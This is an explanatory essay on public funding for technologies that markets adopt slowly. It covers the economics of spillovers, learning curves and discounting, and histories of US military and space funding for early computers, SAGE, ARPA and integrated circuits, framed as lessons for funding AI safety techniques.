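# Public funding for technologies that markets adopt too slowly, from early computing to AI safety

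## Why would a useful technology fail to pay the people who develop it early?

Public funding for early technology is money that governments spend on a technology before ordinary customers are willing to buy it. American computing is the usual example. Federal money paid for the development of most of the country's early digital computers, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. The armed forces were among the main customers. *Intermediary funding* is money from a government, foundation or company that supports a technology, as a funder or buyer, between its invention and the time when ordinary customers would pay for it.

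This history is relevant to AI safety techniques, which are methods for making an AI system less likely to cause serious harm or for finding out whether it will. Buyers pay for some of these techniques and ignore others. A government or foundation could in principle fund the rest until buyers start paying for them, if they ever do.

Whether a technology eventually finds buyers depends on why it lacks them at first. Sometimes rivals copy the developer's knowledge, early units cost too much, or customers need decades to reorganize their work around the technology. A market exists in all these cases, but it comes late or pays a rival instead of the developer. A technique that protects strangers from harm may lack buyers even in the long run, because the people who benefit are not the people buying.

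### Rivals copy the knowledge

When a firm discovers something, other firms learn from it by reading the patent, taking the product apart or hiring the engineers. *Appropriability* is how much of an innovation's value its developer can capture, and it is low when a discovery is easy to copy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes rivals as free-riding on results that "spill over" to them. A *spillover* is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the work. It is one form of *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

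Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 gave the argument its standard form. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* began from the claim that invention produces information, which is hard to sell. One more person can use it at almost no extra cost, so society does best if everybody has it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Any customer can also pass copies to others.

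Patents partly solve this problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But the discovery might also lead a second inventor to test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make him pay for that use. Arrow concluded that the problem would be worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for more research.

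Nelson (2006) revisited his early paper on basic research in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. He still held that patents on basic findings slow a field down, because progress needs many people working from the same science, but he admitted that he had been wrong to assume the law would not allow such patents.

Firms do pay for some research of this kind. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) describes how nylon came out of research at Du Pont that began with no practical aim. Du Pont paid for it because the company expected to find a use for almost any advance in chemistry. A big company can also insure itself by running many projects at once, as Arrow noted.

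But size can weaken a firm's incentive to invent. A monopolist that earns a profit of P before an invention and P′ after it gains only P′ − P by inventing. An outsider who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry can collect as much as P′, if the invention cuts costs steeply enough. IBM, for example, pioneered relational databases (the now common kind that stores information in linked tables) but held them back because they threatened products it already sold. A Berkeley project with National Science Foundation money spread the idea instead.

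Competition can also produce too much research. A firm may redesign a whole product to take a rival's customers with a feature they barely value, or spend heavily to file a patent a week earlier. The National Research Council reviewed these cases and judged that there is still too little investment in research overall, except perhaps where interest rates are very high and extra research money yields little new knowledge. Because that judgement is about total investment, it doesn't establish whether any particular technology gets too little.

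### The first units cost the most

A new device is expensive at first partly because its makers are still learning to make it. The cost per unit falls as cumulative production grows, a relation known as the learning curve. Suppose a firm makes its first thousand units at an average cost of $500, while customers will pay only $200. It loses $300,000 but learns to make the device for $150. If only that firm had the experience, the loss would be an ordinary investment that later sales would repay. But if a rival can hire a few of its engineers and start at close to $150, competition will push the price towards that level before the first firm has earned its money back.

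So the case for outside money depends on how fast production experience spreads to other firms. Arrow thought that it spreads only partly. In his account, a business learns about production and demand as a by-product of its daily work, and outsiders can get the same knowledge only with special effort, though staff who change jobs take some of it with them. Occasionally the pioneer gives it away. David and Wright (1999) recount in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that Ford's assembly methods spread quickly through American industry in the 1920s because Ford openly promoted the engineering details. By then Ford had a mass market for its cars and could afford to share its methods, unlike a firm still selling below cost.

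### Customers take decades to reorganise

The electric dynamo, which generates current, is the standard example of slow adoption. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that in 1899 they still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and that 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

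In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) explains what the factories had to change. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to every machine. The machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. The first electric factories kept this system and only replaced the engine with a motor. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys.

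The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. This required a new factory, and David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to the fact that replacing a serviceable old one was unprofitable. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, so habit and old buildings were not the only causes. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after three decades at under 1 per cent. David and Wright attribute part of this growth to a change in the labour market after mass immigration ended.

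The owners who kept their steam engines made no mistake, and slow adoption like this is not in itself a market failure. But it harms the developer, whose income arrives decades after the expense, often when the patents have expired. Computing has had waits of similar length. Research on speech recognition began by the early 1970s but did not lead to a successful product for continuous speech on personal computers until 1997. The National Research Council found that companies such as IBM and AT&T, which had started small artificial intelligence programmes in the 1950s, cut them back once it became clear that fundamental work might bring nothing to market for more than a decade.

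### What waiting does to the value of a project

Discounting explains why such firms withdraw. An investor who could earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere values a dollar due in *n* years at 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ dollars today. A payment of $100 million every year forever, starting one year from now, is worth $100 million divided by *r* today.

Take a project that yields $100 million a year for ever, with the first payment at the end of year 15. At the end of year 14 the stream is worth 100/*r* million dollars, and fourteen years of discounting bring it back to the present:

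value today = (100/*r*) / (1 + *r*)¹⁴ million dollars

| | Discount rate 15% | Discount rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole value | $94 million | $2.2 billion |
| Developer's share, if it captures a fifth | $19 million | $441 million |

If the project costs $150 million today, a developer who needs a 15 per cent annual return and captures a fifth of the value would put the present value of its share at $19 million and turn the project down. A government that discounts at 3 per cent a year and counts the benefits to everyone would put their present value at $2.2 billion and accept.

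Delay is the main obstacle in this example. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, the developer would refuse even if it kept all the value, because the present value of $94 million is less than the $150 million cost. At 3 per cent, it would go ahead even if it kept only a fifth. The break-even rate is about 12.6 per cent for a developer who keeps everything and about 5.9 per cent for one who keeps a fifth. If the project cost $500 million, losing four-fifths of the value to others would be enough to stop it, even at 3 per cent.

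These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the payments are certain, keep their value after inflation and never stop, and that nobody else later develops the same technology for less. It also treats both the 15 and 3 per cent rates as compensation for waiting, although much of a private investor's 15 per cent compensates for risk, and government funding does not make a project safe. Arrow argued that a government can bear risks that a firm cannot, and that society should take on any project whose expected return beats the market rate, however widely the results may vary. Nelson came to distrust this framing. He wrote that in real research people often fail to imagine the path that events take, let alone give it a probability.

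*R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that owners have reason to care about a firm's distant profits because they receive the discounted value of those profits when they sell. The popular explanation that managers neglect distant profits because they will have retired by then therefore deserves less weight. Buyers still apply their own discount rate, so the figures in the table still hold.

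### A late market and a missing one

If the developer captures none of a technology's value, the technology has no private value at any discount rate. This is nearly the case for techniques that prevent harm to third parties.

In old shaft-driven factories, belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the holes. Owners often paid for costly enclosures called belt towers because a fire would have burned their own building. The smoke from the steam engine, however, fell largely on the neighbours. A filter to catch it would have cost the owner money and given him nothing to sell, even after thirty years of falling filter prices. An owner buys a filter when the law requires it, or when the neighbours can sue him for the damage.

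In Arrow's account, competition works well only when everything that matters to people's welfare is traded on some market. Clean air over a town is not, because nobody can own and sell it. Anyone providing intermediary funding for a technology whose market is merely late can expect to stop paying when customers arrive. If the market is missing, as with clean air, the funder can make the technique better and cheaper, but someone must keep paying for its use unless a legislature or a court creates the demand.

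Many techniques protect both the buyer and other people. A fire precaution protects a building's owner and the neighbours, so the owner buys some protection, but less than the neighbours would like. Insurance can reduce the amount further because, as Arrow observed, a policy that covers the owner's loss weakens the owner's motive to prevent it. Harm from AI systems can likewise fall on the customer, on outsiders or on both.

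### Push, pull and the choice of what to fund

A funder can try to fill one of these gaps in two ways. *Technology push* means paying for research in advance, and *demand pull* means buying the result or promising to buy it. Governments can do both through *procurement*, the purchase of goods, services or research for their own use.

Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, described two ways the US military had bought new aircraft in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps announced in general terms the aircraft it wanted. Companies built prototypes with their own money, usually one to three each, and the Air Corps flew them against each other at Dayton, Ohio. The winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force was choosing among drawings and then paying the winner's development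 costs plus a fee. A new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk.

Hitch disliked the results of the newer method, in which the Air Force chose a company at the design stage. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic promise, and after the award no competitor remained to hold the winner to it. Arrow described a contract that repays all costs as a kind of insurance, which weakens the contractor's incentive to make an effort. Pull funding, in which the buyer pays only for a product that works, avoids that problem. It also gives a firm a customer for the expensive early units, but it fails when no firm can raise the development money. An advance market commitment is a form of pull funding in which a buyer makes a binding promise, before the product exists, to pay a set price for it if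 it meets a stated specification.

Under either method somebody has to decide what is worth funding, and the standard objection is that officials choose no better than investors do. Hitch thought that governments were biased against risky research and centralised their decisions too much. In Nelson's survey of invention, the history of the jet engine counts against both public and private judgement. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, could not interest the British government in his engine, and the established engine makers did not back the jet either. He got his money through a small investment bank, and between 1936 and the middle of 1939 his company showed, for about $100,000, that the engine was practical. The company lacked the funds and experience to finish the job, so the government took over development in 1941.

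The best reply is that a government buying for its own use has reason to know what it needs, even if its officials aren't especially wise, and it finds out whether the technology works because it has to use it. The National Research Council traces federal spending on computing to such needs: the nuclear weapons agencies could not have designed their weapons without simulations run on large computers, and the space agency needed reliable computers to control its spacecraft.

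A government agency may know what it needs without knowing how to engineer it. Nelson cites a history of aircraft engines in which the US Army insisted on its original figure for coolant temperature, which alone was enough to put the engine behind its competitors. Military engine programmes fully succeeded only where the services let firms settle the details. The argument that government knows its own needs also applies only to technology it will use itself. According to the National Research Council, the civilian by-products of a military programme are free only if the programme was worth having for its own sake. An agency that funds a technology mainly to benefit others cannot rely on that justification, and has to defend its choice on the same terms as any other investor.

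## How did military customers pay for the first computers?

In 1943 the US Army needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim, faster than people could calculate them. It paid a team at the University of Pennsylvania to build an electronic machine for the job. The machine, called ENIAC, filled a room and, as Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) recounts, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes. It started work late in 1945, after the war had ended, and its first task was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

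Operators had to rewire the ENIAC for each new problem. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a successor called the EDVAC, which would hold its instructions in memory. Changing the problem then meant only loading new instructions. Later computers followed this stored-program design, and the armed forces paid for many of the early ones. The economist Kenneth Flamm listed at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reprints the list, which includes these machines:

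| Machine | Source of money | First ran | Estimated cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | Army | 1945 | $750,000 |
| SEAC | Air Force | 1950 | $188,000 |
| UNIVAC | Army (through the Census Bureau), Air Force | 1951 | $400,000–500,000 |
| Whirlwind | Navy, Air Force | 1951 | $4–5 million |
| Princeton IAS computer | Army, Navy, Atomic Energy Commission, the electronics company RCA | 1951 | $650,000 |
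| CALDIC | Navy | 1951 | $95,000 |
| ERA 1103 (20 built) | Navy, National Security Agency | 1953 | $895,000 |
| IBM NORC | Navy | 1955 | $2.5 million |

The government spent little on early computers compared with missiles and aircraft. By 1950 it was putting $15 million to $20 million a year into computing, according to the National Research Council, which estimates that government money made up about three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960. Each agency bought for its own work without coordinating with the others, and critics could point to waste and duplicated effort. But the overlap also gave some protection against failure. When the UNIVAC fell behind schedule, the National Bureau of Standards, which was managing the order, built its own computer, the SEAC, which in 1950 became the first working stored-program computer in the United States.

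The nuclear weapons laboratories helped mainly as customers. IBM built its 701 computer in the early 1950s partly on the assurance that Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. In 1955 Livermore ordered a supercomputer, the LARC, from Remington Rand. The specification required the competing companies to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which advanced the technology before anyone had built the machine.

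### From a flight simulator to air defence

Whirlwind, the most expensive machine on Flamm's list, began as a Navy project to build a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy wanted one simulator that could imitate any aircraft, because until then each new design had needed its own. Jay Forrester, who led the computing side of the project at MIT, found that analogue machines were too slow to respond to a pilot in real time. In 1946 he switched to a digital computer, and flight simulation became only one of its intended uses.

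Whirlwind's costs rose as the project became more ambitious. Forrester had planned a two-year programme for $875,000, but by 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. By 1949 it was taking nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The office planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, which might have ended the project.

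After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Whirlwind gained a new purpose in air defence. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on the subject, realised that a computer fast enough for a simulator might also track bombers from radar reports, and persuaded the Air Force to pay for it. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind and the Navy $3.6 million, far more than Flamm's estimate for the machine alone.

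This history suggests that military buyers do not always know what they need. The Navy had tried to cut back a computer that the Air Force then found it wanted, and matching the computer to the Air Force's need depended on one man who knew about both the machine and the bombers. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) applies a theory from organisational sociology to the resulting air-defence system, according to which solutions and problems in a large bureaucracy can arise separately and then meet by chance.

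The system, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), had to combine reports from radars on land, ships and aircraft into one picture of the sky. It had 23 direction centres, though other counts range from 22 to 27. At each centre, a computer displayed data from more than 100 sources on screens, where operators identified and tracked aircraft. An identical computer was kept ready in case the first failed. The equipment at each centre weighed 250 tons, contained more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and used three million watts, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998).

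The Air Force finished SAGE in 1963, at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, and the Computer History Museum describes the system's value at that point as questionable. Its civilian by-products can therefore hardly be counted as a free addition to its military value.

### What SAGE left to industry

Whirlwind still had large by-products, including magnetic-core memory. Forrester needed fast, reliable memory. Other machines stored data as pulses of sound travelling through mercury, which was too slow for him, or as electric charges in special tubes, which were expensive and unreliable. He turned to magnetic cores, small rings that each store one binary digit in the direction of their magnetism. By 1953 Whirlwind ran entirely on core memory and could fetch data in nine millionths of a second. Within five years core memory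 had displaced every other kind, and it stayed dominant until 1973. MIT licensed it widely and earned $25 million in royalties on sales outside government, more than the Navy and Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind.

SAGE also needed far more programmers than existed. RAND, a research organisation that then worked only for the Air Force, took on the software and trained hundreds of people. In 1956 it spun off the work as the Systems Development Corporation. Air Force pay scales limited the new company's salaries, and it did not try to match higher offers from outside. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. The civilian industry thus gained programmers whose training the Air Force had paid for. One of them said in the early 1980s that a large data-processing project of the 1970s would quite probably have had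 a SAGE veteran on it.

American Airlines bought the best-known civilian descendant of SAGE. The airline's agents had kept bookings on handwritten cards, which led to clerical errors and oversold flights. In 1953 an IBM salesman, Blair Smith, happened to sit next to the airline's president on a flight, which led to a joint project called SABRE. The airline committed about $40 million to it, according to IBM's *Sabre*. Smith recalled that SAGE "was the only precedent we had". SAGE's radar stations had sent their readings over telephone lines to a central computer, which compared them with what the Air Force knew about friendly aircraft. SABRE's reservation desks sent their requests to a central computer the same way, and it checked them against the seats available.

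SABRE still took 400 person-years of new work, by Sabre's own count. It was fully operational in 1964, and by the mid-1960s it was handling 7,500 reservations an hour. IBM claims that it cut the average time for a reservation from 90 minutes to several seconds. The Computer History Museum notes that SABRE was not the first computerised reservation system, though it became very influential. Twenty years after the Navy asked for its simulator, a commercial customer was paying for real-time computing out of its own budget.

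### IBM's money and IBM's skill

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million from them. By IBM's own account, the project brought in 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Its competitors depended on government money too. Flamm estimated that federal funds paid for 59 per cent of the computer-related research and development at seven leading companies between 1949 and 1959: General Electric, IBM, Sperry Rand, AT&T, Raytheon, RCA and Computer Control Corporation. Federal contracts still covered about 35 per cent of IBM's research and development in 1963. These figures don't show how much of the work the companies would have done with their own money.

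The IBM 650, a smaller computer that sold mostly to businesses, shows how government demand could affect a commercial decision. When IBM was deciding whether to put the 650 into full development, it forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. Without those 50, the fixed development cost per machine would have been a quarter higher. Mowery calls the government purchases crucial to the decision. IBM eventually sold 1,800 machines, about seven times its forecast, and the 50 expected federal orders came to less than 3 per cent of that total, but they mattered because IBM did not yet know how many businesses wanted a computer.

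Historians disagree about how much credit the government deserves for the industry's success. Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, told Nextgov that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist". He thinks the few professors working on electronic circuits in the early 1940s would have run out of money, and no other country could have taken over. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The National Research Council, which also gives the government a large role, cautions that we cannot know from history what direction computing would have taken without federal support.

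A more modest claim is that SAGE made IBM rich enough to dominate the computer business that followed. *History of Computing #1*, an article from the magazine Dr. Dobb's, suggests that without the $500 million it reportedly earned from SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money or the technical knowledge to develop System/360, the family of compatible computers it launched in 1964. The technical argument is plausible, since IBM's 704 and later machines drew on SAGE's core memory. The financial argument is weaker, because IBM describes System/360 as a $5 billion gamble, ten times what it reportedly earned from SAGE.

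The historian Steven Usselman, whom Mowery cites, puts more weight on what IBM already knew. For decades it had made tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards for large organisations, and computers needed much the same mix of skills. Its factory at Endicott, New York, was good at making precise, fast-moving machinery, which helped it make the printers and disk drives that businesses needed as much as the computer itself. IBM's salesmen also knew the customers.

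Federal money reached all seven companies in Flamm's estimate, so it can't explain why IBM pulled ahead of the others. Remington Rand, later part of Sperry Rand, owned Eckert and Mauchly's company and had federal orders for the UNIVAC, but still fell far behind. IBM's commercial skill explains its lead much better. But that skill doesn't explain the origins of core memory or the trained programmers, where the military's role is hard to dispute.

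### Why the armed forces shared the results

Other companies could enter the business because much of the early technology was free to copy. Von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable, so anybody could build a stored-program computer. The plans for his machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton were sent to government and university laboratories. At least five laboratories built copies, including the ILLIAC, the MANIAC and RAND's JOHNNIAC.

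In October 1945, before the ENIAC was fully working, officials at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed to declassify the machine's design as soon as it ran successfully. Mowery thinks the U.S. armed services wanted a large industry and many researchers to draw on, because a few secret laboratories could not develop computers far enough. The British and Soviet armed forces took the opposite approach. According to Nextgov, Britain destroyed its wartime electronic code-breaking machines, called Colossus, in 1945 because it believed the technology was too powerful for peacetime.

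The comparison with Britain suggests that secrecy did harm, but can't prove it, because the United States also spent far more on military electronics research. Openness hurt the inventors too. Eckert and Mauchly lost any chance of a patent on the stored-program idea, and in 1950 they sold their company to Remington Rand. The loss of patent protection discouraged investment less than it usually would, because the Army had already paid for the work.

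Antitrust law also made it easier for new companies to enter the computer industry. In 1956 IBM settled a federal suit through a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that required it to license its patents at low royalties. Mowery thinks the suit also made IBM less willing to pursue companies that infringed its patents. The new computer companies that military procurement attracted in the late 1950s and 1960s could therefore use IBM's patents cheaply.

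### Research for customers who did not exist yet

By 1966 federal installations made up at most 10 per cent of the computers in the country. Businesses were buying computers from IBM and its rivals, and defence research money moved towards technologies that nobody was selling. Much of this money came through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the Defense Department founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1962 ARPA opened the Information Processing Techniques Office and chose J.C.R. Licklider to run it. Licklider was a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively.

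ARPA's computing office had a budget of $9 million in 1962 and $23 million in 1970. Its managers were mostly researchers on short appointments, and they did not send proposals to other scientists for review. A manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. The office gave multi-year contracts to large groups at a few universities, and each head of the office could choose his successor, which kept the programme's direction consistent through the 1960s. This gave a few people a great deal of power, and some people worried that the whole field was being directed towards military needs.

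Licklider's first large project was time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to himself. Sharing a large computer made economic sense because its power rose roughly with the square of its price. Ten users who pooled their money could buy a machine 100 times as powerful as any of them could afford alone, so each would get ten times as much computing. Licklider presented the work to the military as a contribution to command and control, though his own aims were much broader. Between 1963 and 1970 his Project MAC at MIT received $25 million. It started with a system that MIT had developed with National Science Foundation money, then built a larger one with General Electric because IBM would not modify its machines. Commercial customers followed within a few years. By 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time-shared computing, in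 a market worth $20 million.

The ARPANET took much longer to find a commercial use. ARPA paid the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman to connect the computers at its contractors' sites through a packet-switching network, which breaks messages into small blocks and sends each one separately. The network had 4 nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later. Its first users were researchers ARPA already funded, so the agency could supply both the technology and the people to test it. They developed e-mail and agreed on common standards, and ARPA then paid for the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. The internet that grew out of this work matured only in the early 1990s, after the National Science Foundation had funded a larger network for universities.

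Artificial intelligence took just as long to reach the market. ARPA funded it from the early 1960s, and this support included $1 million for MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory through Project MAC. One of the first practical results was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. An early example, DENDRAL, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules. Companies began to build similar systems for medicine and engineering in the mid-1970s. Similarly, methods for shading three-dimensional computer images were developed with defence money in the 1960s but did not reach consumer products until the 1990s.

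The government also lost patience with some research, and cut its funding for machine translation when early results disappointed. In 1969, with opposition to the Vietnam War growing, Congress barred the military from funding research that had no direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. The law was short-lived, but it pushed ARPA towards work that could be applied sooner. By 1975 defence funding for mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades.

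### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In the 1980s DARPA tried to make AI ready for practical use on a schedule. Its Strategic Computing Program ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost more than $1 billion, according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). Japan had announced a large AI programme in 1982, and the Reagan administration wanted to respond. DARPA planned to build faster chips and computers with many processors working in parallel, use them to improve machine vision, speech and language, and finally build general-purpose expert systems. It planned to demonstrate the technology in a self-driving vehicle for rough country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

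The programme's leaders disagreed about how to reach its goals. Robert Kahn, who ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, favoured technology push, which meant funding chips, computers and software broadly and expecting applications to follow. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, thought specific military applications should drive the research. Congress would pay only if the plan had concrete objectives and milestones, so DARPA rewrote it in 1983 to follow Cooper's approach. Critics warned the next year that the plan depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule, and that a delay in one part would hold up everything that relied on it.

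The general-purpose AI systems never appeared. A vision system that worked for a vehicle could not be reused in a factory, and expert systems worked only on the subjects they were designed for. Budget cuts from 1985 made things worse, but Salisbury notes that faster computers had not solved the main problems, which suggests that more money alone would not have saved the programme. After 1988 DARPA stopped mentioning it in testimony to Congress. Speech recognition and language understanding did much better, and both moved into military and commercial use. Salisbury counts these as real gains but doubts that they justified the cost.

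Strategic Computing set dates for inventions that nobody had yet demonstrated, whereas Whirlwind was already running with core memory before the Air Force bought production versions for SAGE. SAGE was also built around a military application, and it worked as engineering, so Cooper's preference for applications does not fully explain Strategic Computing's problems. DARPA later returned to self-driving vehicles by holding open competitions. A Stanford team won the second one in 2005, and Google recruited the team to start its own self-driving car project.

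## How did missile and space purchases create a market for integrated circuits, and why did military influence fade?

In the 1950s the US armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. Manufacturers made transistors and other components separately and wired them together, so a large system had thousands of joints that could fail. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds the whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon.

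The armed forces were already paying for research on this problem, but the solution, the integrated circuit, came from outside their programmes. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the industry, describes several of these projects. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which aimed to shrink circuits and automate their assembly. It succeeded technically, but new ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended. The Army put $26 million into its Micromodule Program between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", an attempt to make solid devices that performed a circuit's function without reproducing each of its components.

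### Who paid for Kilby's invention

Jack Kilby, an electrical engineer, joined Texas Instruments in Dallas in 1958. According to *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps 2026), the Army funded his first assignment, which was to build circuits by stacking thin ceramic wafers. Kilby thought this was a dead end because the stacks still needed many soldered joints. He was too new to have any holiday, so he had time to try something else while his colleagues were away. On 12 September 1958 he demonstrated a complete circuit on a single bar of germanium, the semiconductor used in most transistors at the time.

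Slomovic says Kilby worked without government funding, and Mowery says the military supported little of his research. Both claims are consistent with Kreps's account if the Army was paying for the ceramic wafers and Texas Instruments was paying for the time Kilby spent on his own idea.

Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that would meet military requirements. Unlike an advance market commitment, this form of demand pull included no binding promise to buy. But Texas Instruments had good reason to expect customers. In 1954 it had become the first company to sell silicon transistors, which work over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones. They cost $23.95 each that year, compared with $3.56 for a germanium transistor, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated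 Circuit*. Despite the price, the military soon adopted them for radar and missiles, and Texas Instruments had no competitor for three years.

The government did fund integrated circuits once they had been invented. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits, and sponsored a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of about 8,500 separate components. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a paper on the military and microcircuits, argues that the armed forces paid for research and manufacturing methods as well as buying circuits with little concern for price. The comparison to a prize therefore fits the invention better than the years of development that followed.

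Kilby's circuits needed fine gold wires that workers attached by hand. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young company in California, filed a patent for a chip with metal connections laid directly on its surface. Fairchild could make such chips in quantity and began selling its first one in March 1961.

### The orders for Apollo and Minuteman

Ordinary customers had good reasons to wait. Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Engineers also complained that chips would put circuit designers out of work, according to a report of a lecture by Kilby (UT News, *Talk by Nobel Laureate Kilby Kicks Off Electrical and Computer Engineering Distinguished*, 2002). IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its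 System/360 computers. Spacecraft and missile designers, however, would pay a great deal to save weight and space.

Eldon Hall of MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory was in charge of the hardware for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes how he came to use chips. The Navy had first paid Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 circuits so that Hall could test them for a missile computer, but the company was building them by hand and they came too late. Early in 1962 his laboratory ordered 100 chips from Fairchild at $43.50 each, and they arrived within days. A colleague then showed that a computer made from them would be much smaller than the existing design and run 2.5 times as fast.

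NASA approved the change over the objections of rival computer makers, who said the chips' reliability was unproven. It demanded rigorous testing and inspections of the suppliers' factories. Hall built the computer's logic from a single type of chip so that engineers could test it in large numbers and predict its failure rate with more confidence, although this left many of the transistors unused. The guidance computers flew on fourteen missions without a failure.

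Shortly after NASA's decision, the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design custom circuits for it. The Computer History Museum lists 22 of these circuits on one page and 13 on another, *ICs Rocket to Success*. Slomovic credits the Apollo and Minuteman decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production, and notes that both agencies took a considerable risk on a new technology. Kilby also called these two projects the turning point.

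Apollo alone used 60 per cent of the country's chip production in 1963, and Fairchild struggled to keep up. Its process damaged the silicon by heating it for a long time in a very hot furnace. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested growing layers of silicon on the wafer instead, a method others had recently developed for transistors. The proportion of usable chips rose more than 25-fold. Fairchild went on to supply most of the nearly 200,000 chips in the first version of the Apollo computer, at an average price of $20 to $30.

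By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips, and commercial demand was growing quickly. The computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips from Fairchild for a single series of business machines. The leading chip companies were short of factory space and reluctant to use it for Apollo's exacting requirements. Philco, which Ford had bought in 1961, wanted to get back into semiconductors and offered NASA's contractors a lower price. It made most of the 800,000 chips for the version of Apollo's guidance computer that went to the Moon. Apollo had helped to create the chip industry, but within about three years it could no longer rely on the leading companies to take its orders.

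### What an early buyer pays for

A formula for the learning curve shows how much an early buyer must spend before other customers will pay:

C(q) = C(1) × q^(−b)

Here *q* is the number of units made so far, C(1) is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The economist John Tilton, whom Mowery cites, estimated that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling.

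Suppose the first thousand chips cost $50 each, costs fall by 25 per cent per doubling, and commercial customers will start buying at $5. Output is counted in thousands, and *b* is 0.415. After eight doublings, the factory has made 256,000 chips and the cost has fallen to about $5 (50 × 0.75⁸ = 5.01).

If a government buys all of them at cost, it pays about $2.13 million. The same number of chips at $5 each would cost $1.28 million, so the government pays about $850,000 extra for being early. The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve, as the same calculation shows across Tilton's range:

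| Fall in cost per doubling | Chips made before the cost reaches $5 | Early buyer's total bill | Amount above the $5 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.28 million | $9.4 million | $3.0 million |
| 25% | 256,000 | $2.13 million | $0.85 million |
| 30% | 88,000 | $0.83 million | $0.39 million |

An early buyer does not know how steeply costs will fall. One who expects a 30 per cent fall and gets 20 per cent must buy nearly fifteen times as many chips as planned and pay more than seven times the expected premium. Buying too few can also waste the effort. With a 25 per cent fall, a government that needed only 50,000 chips would leave the cost at nearly $10, still twice what commercial customers would pay.

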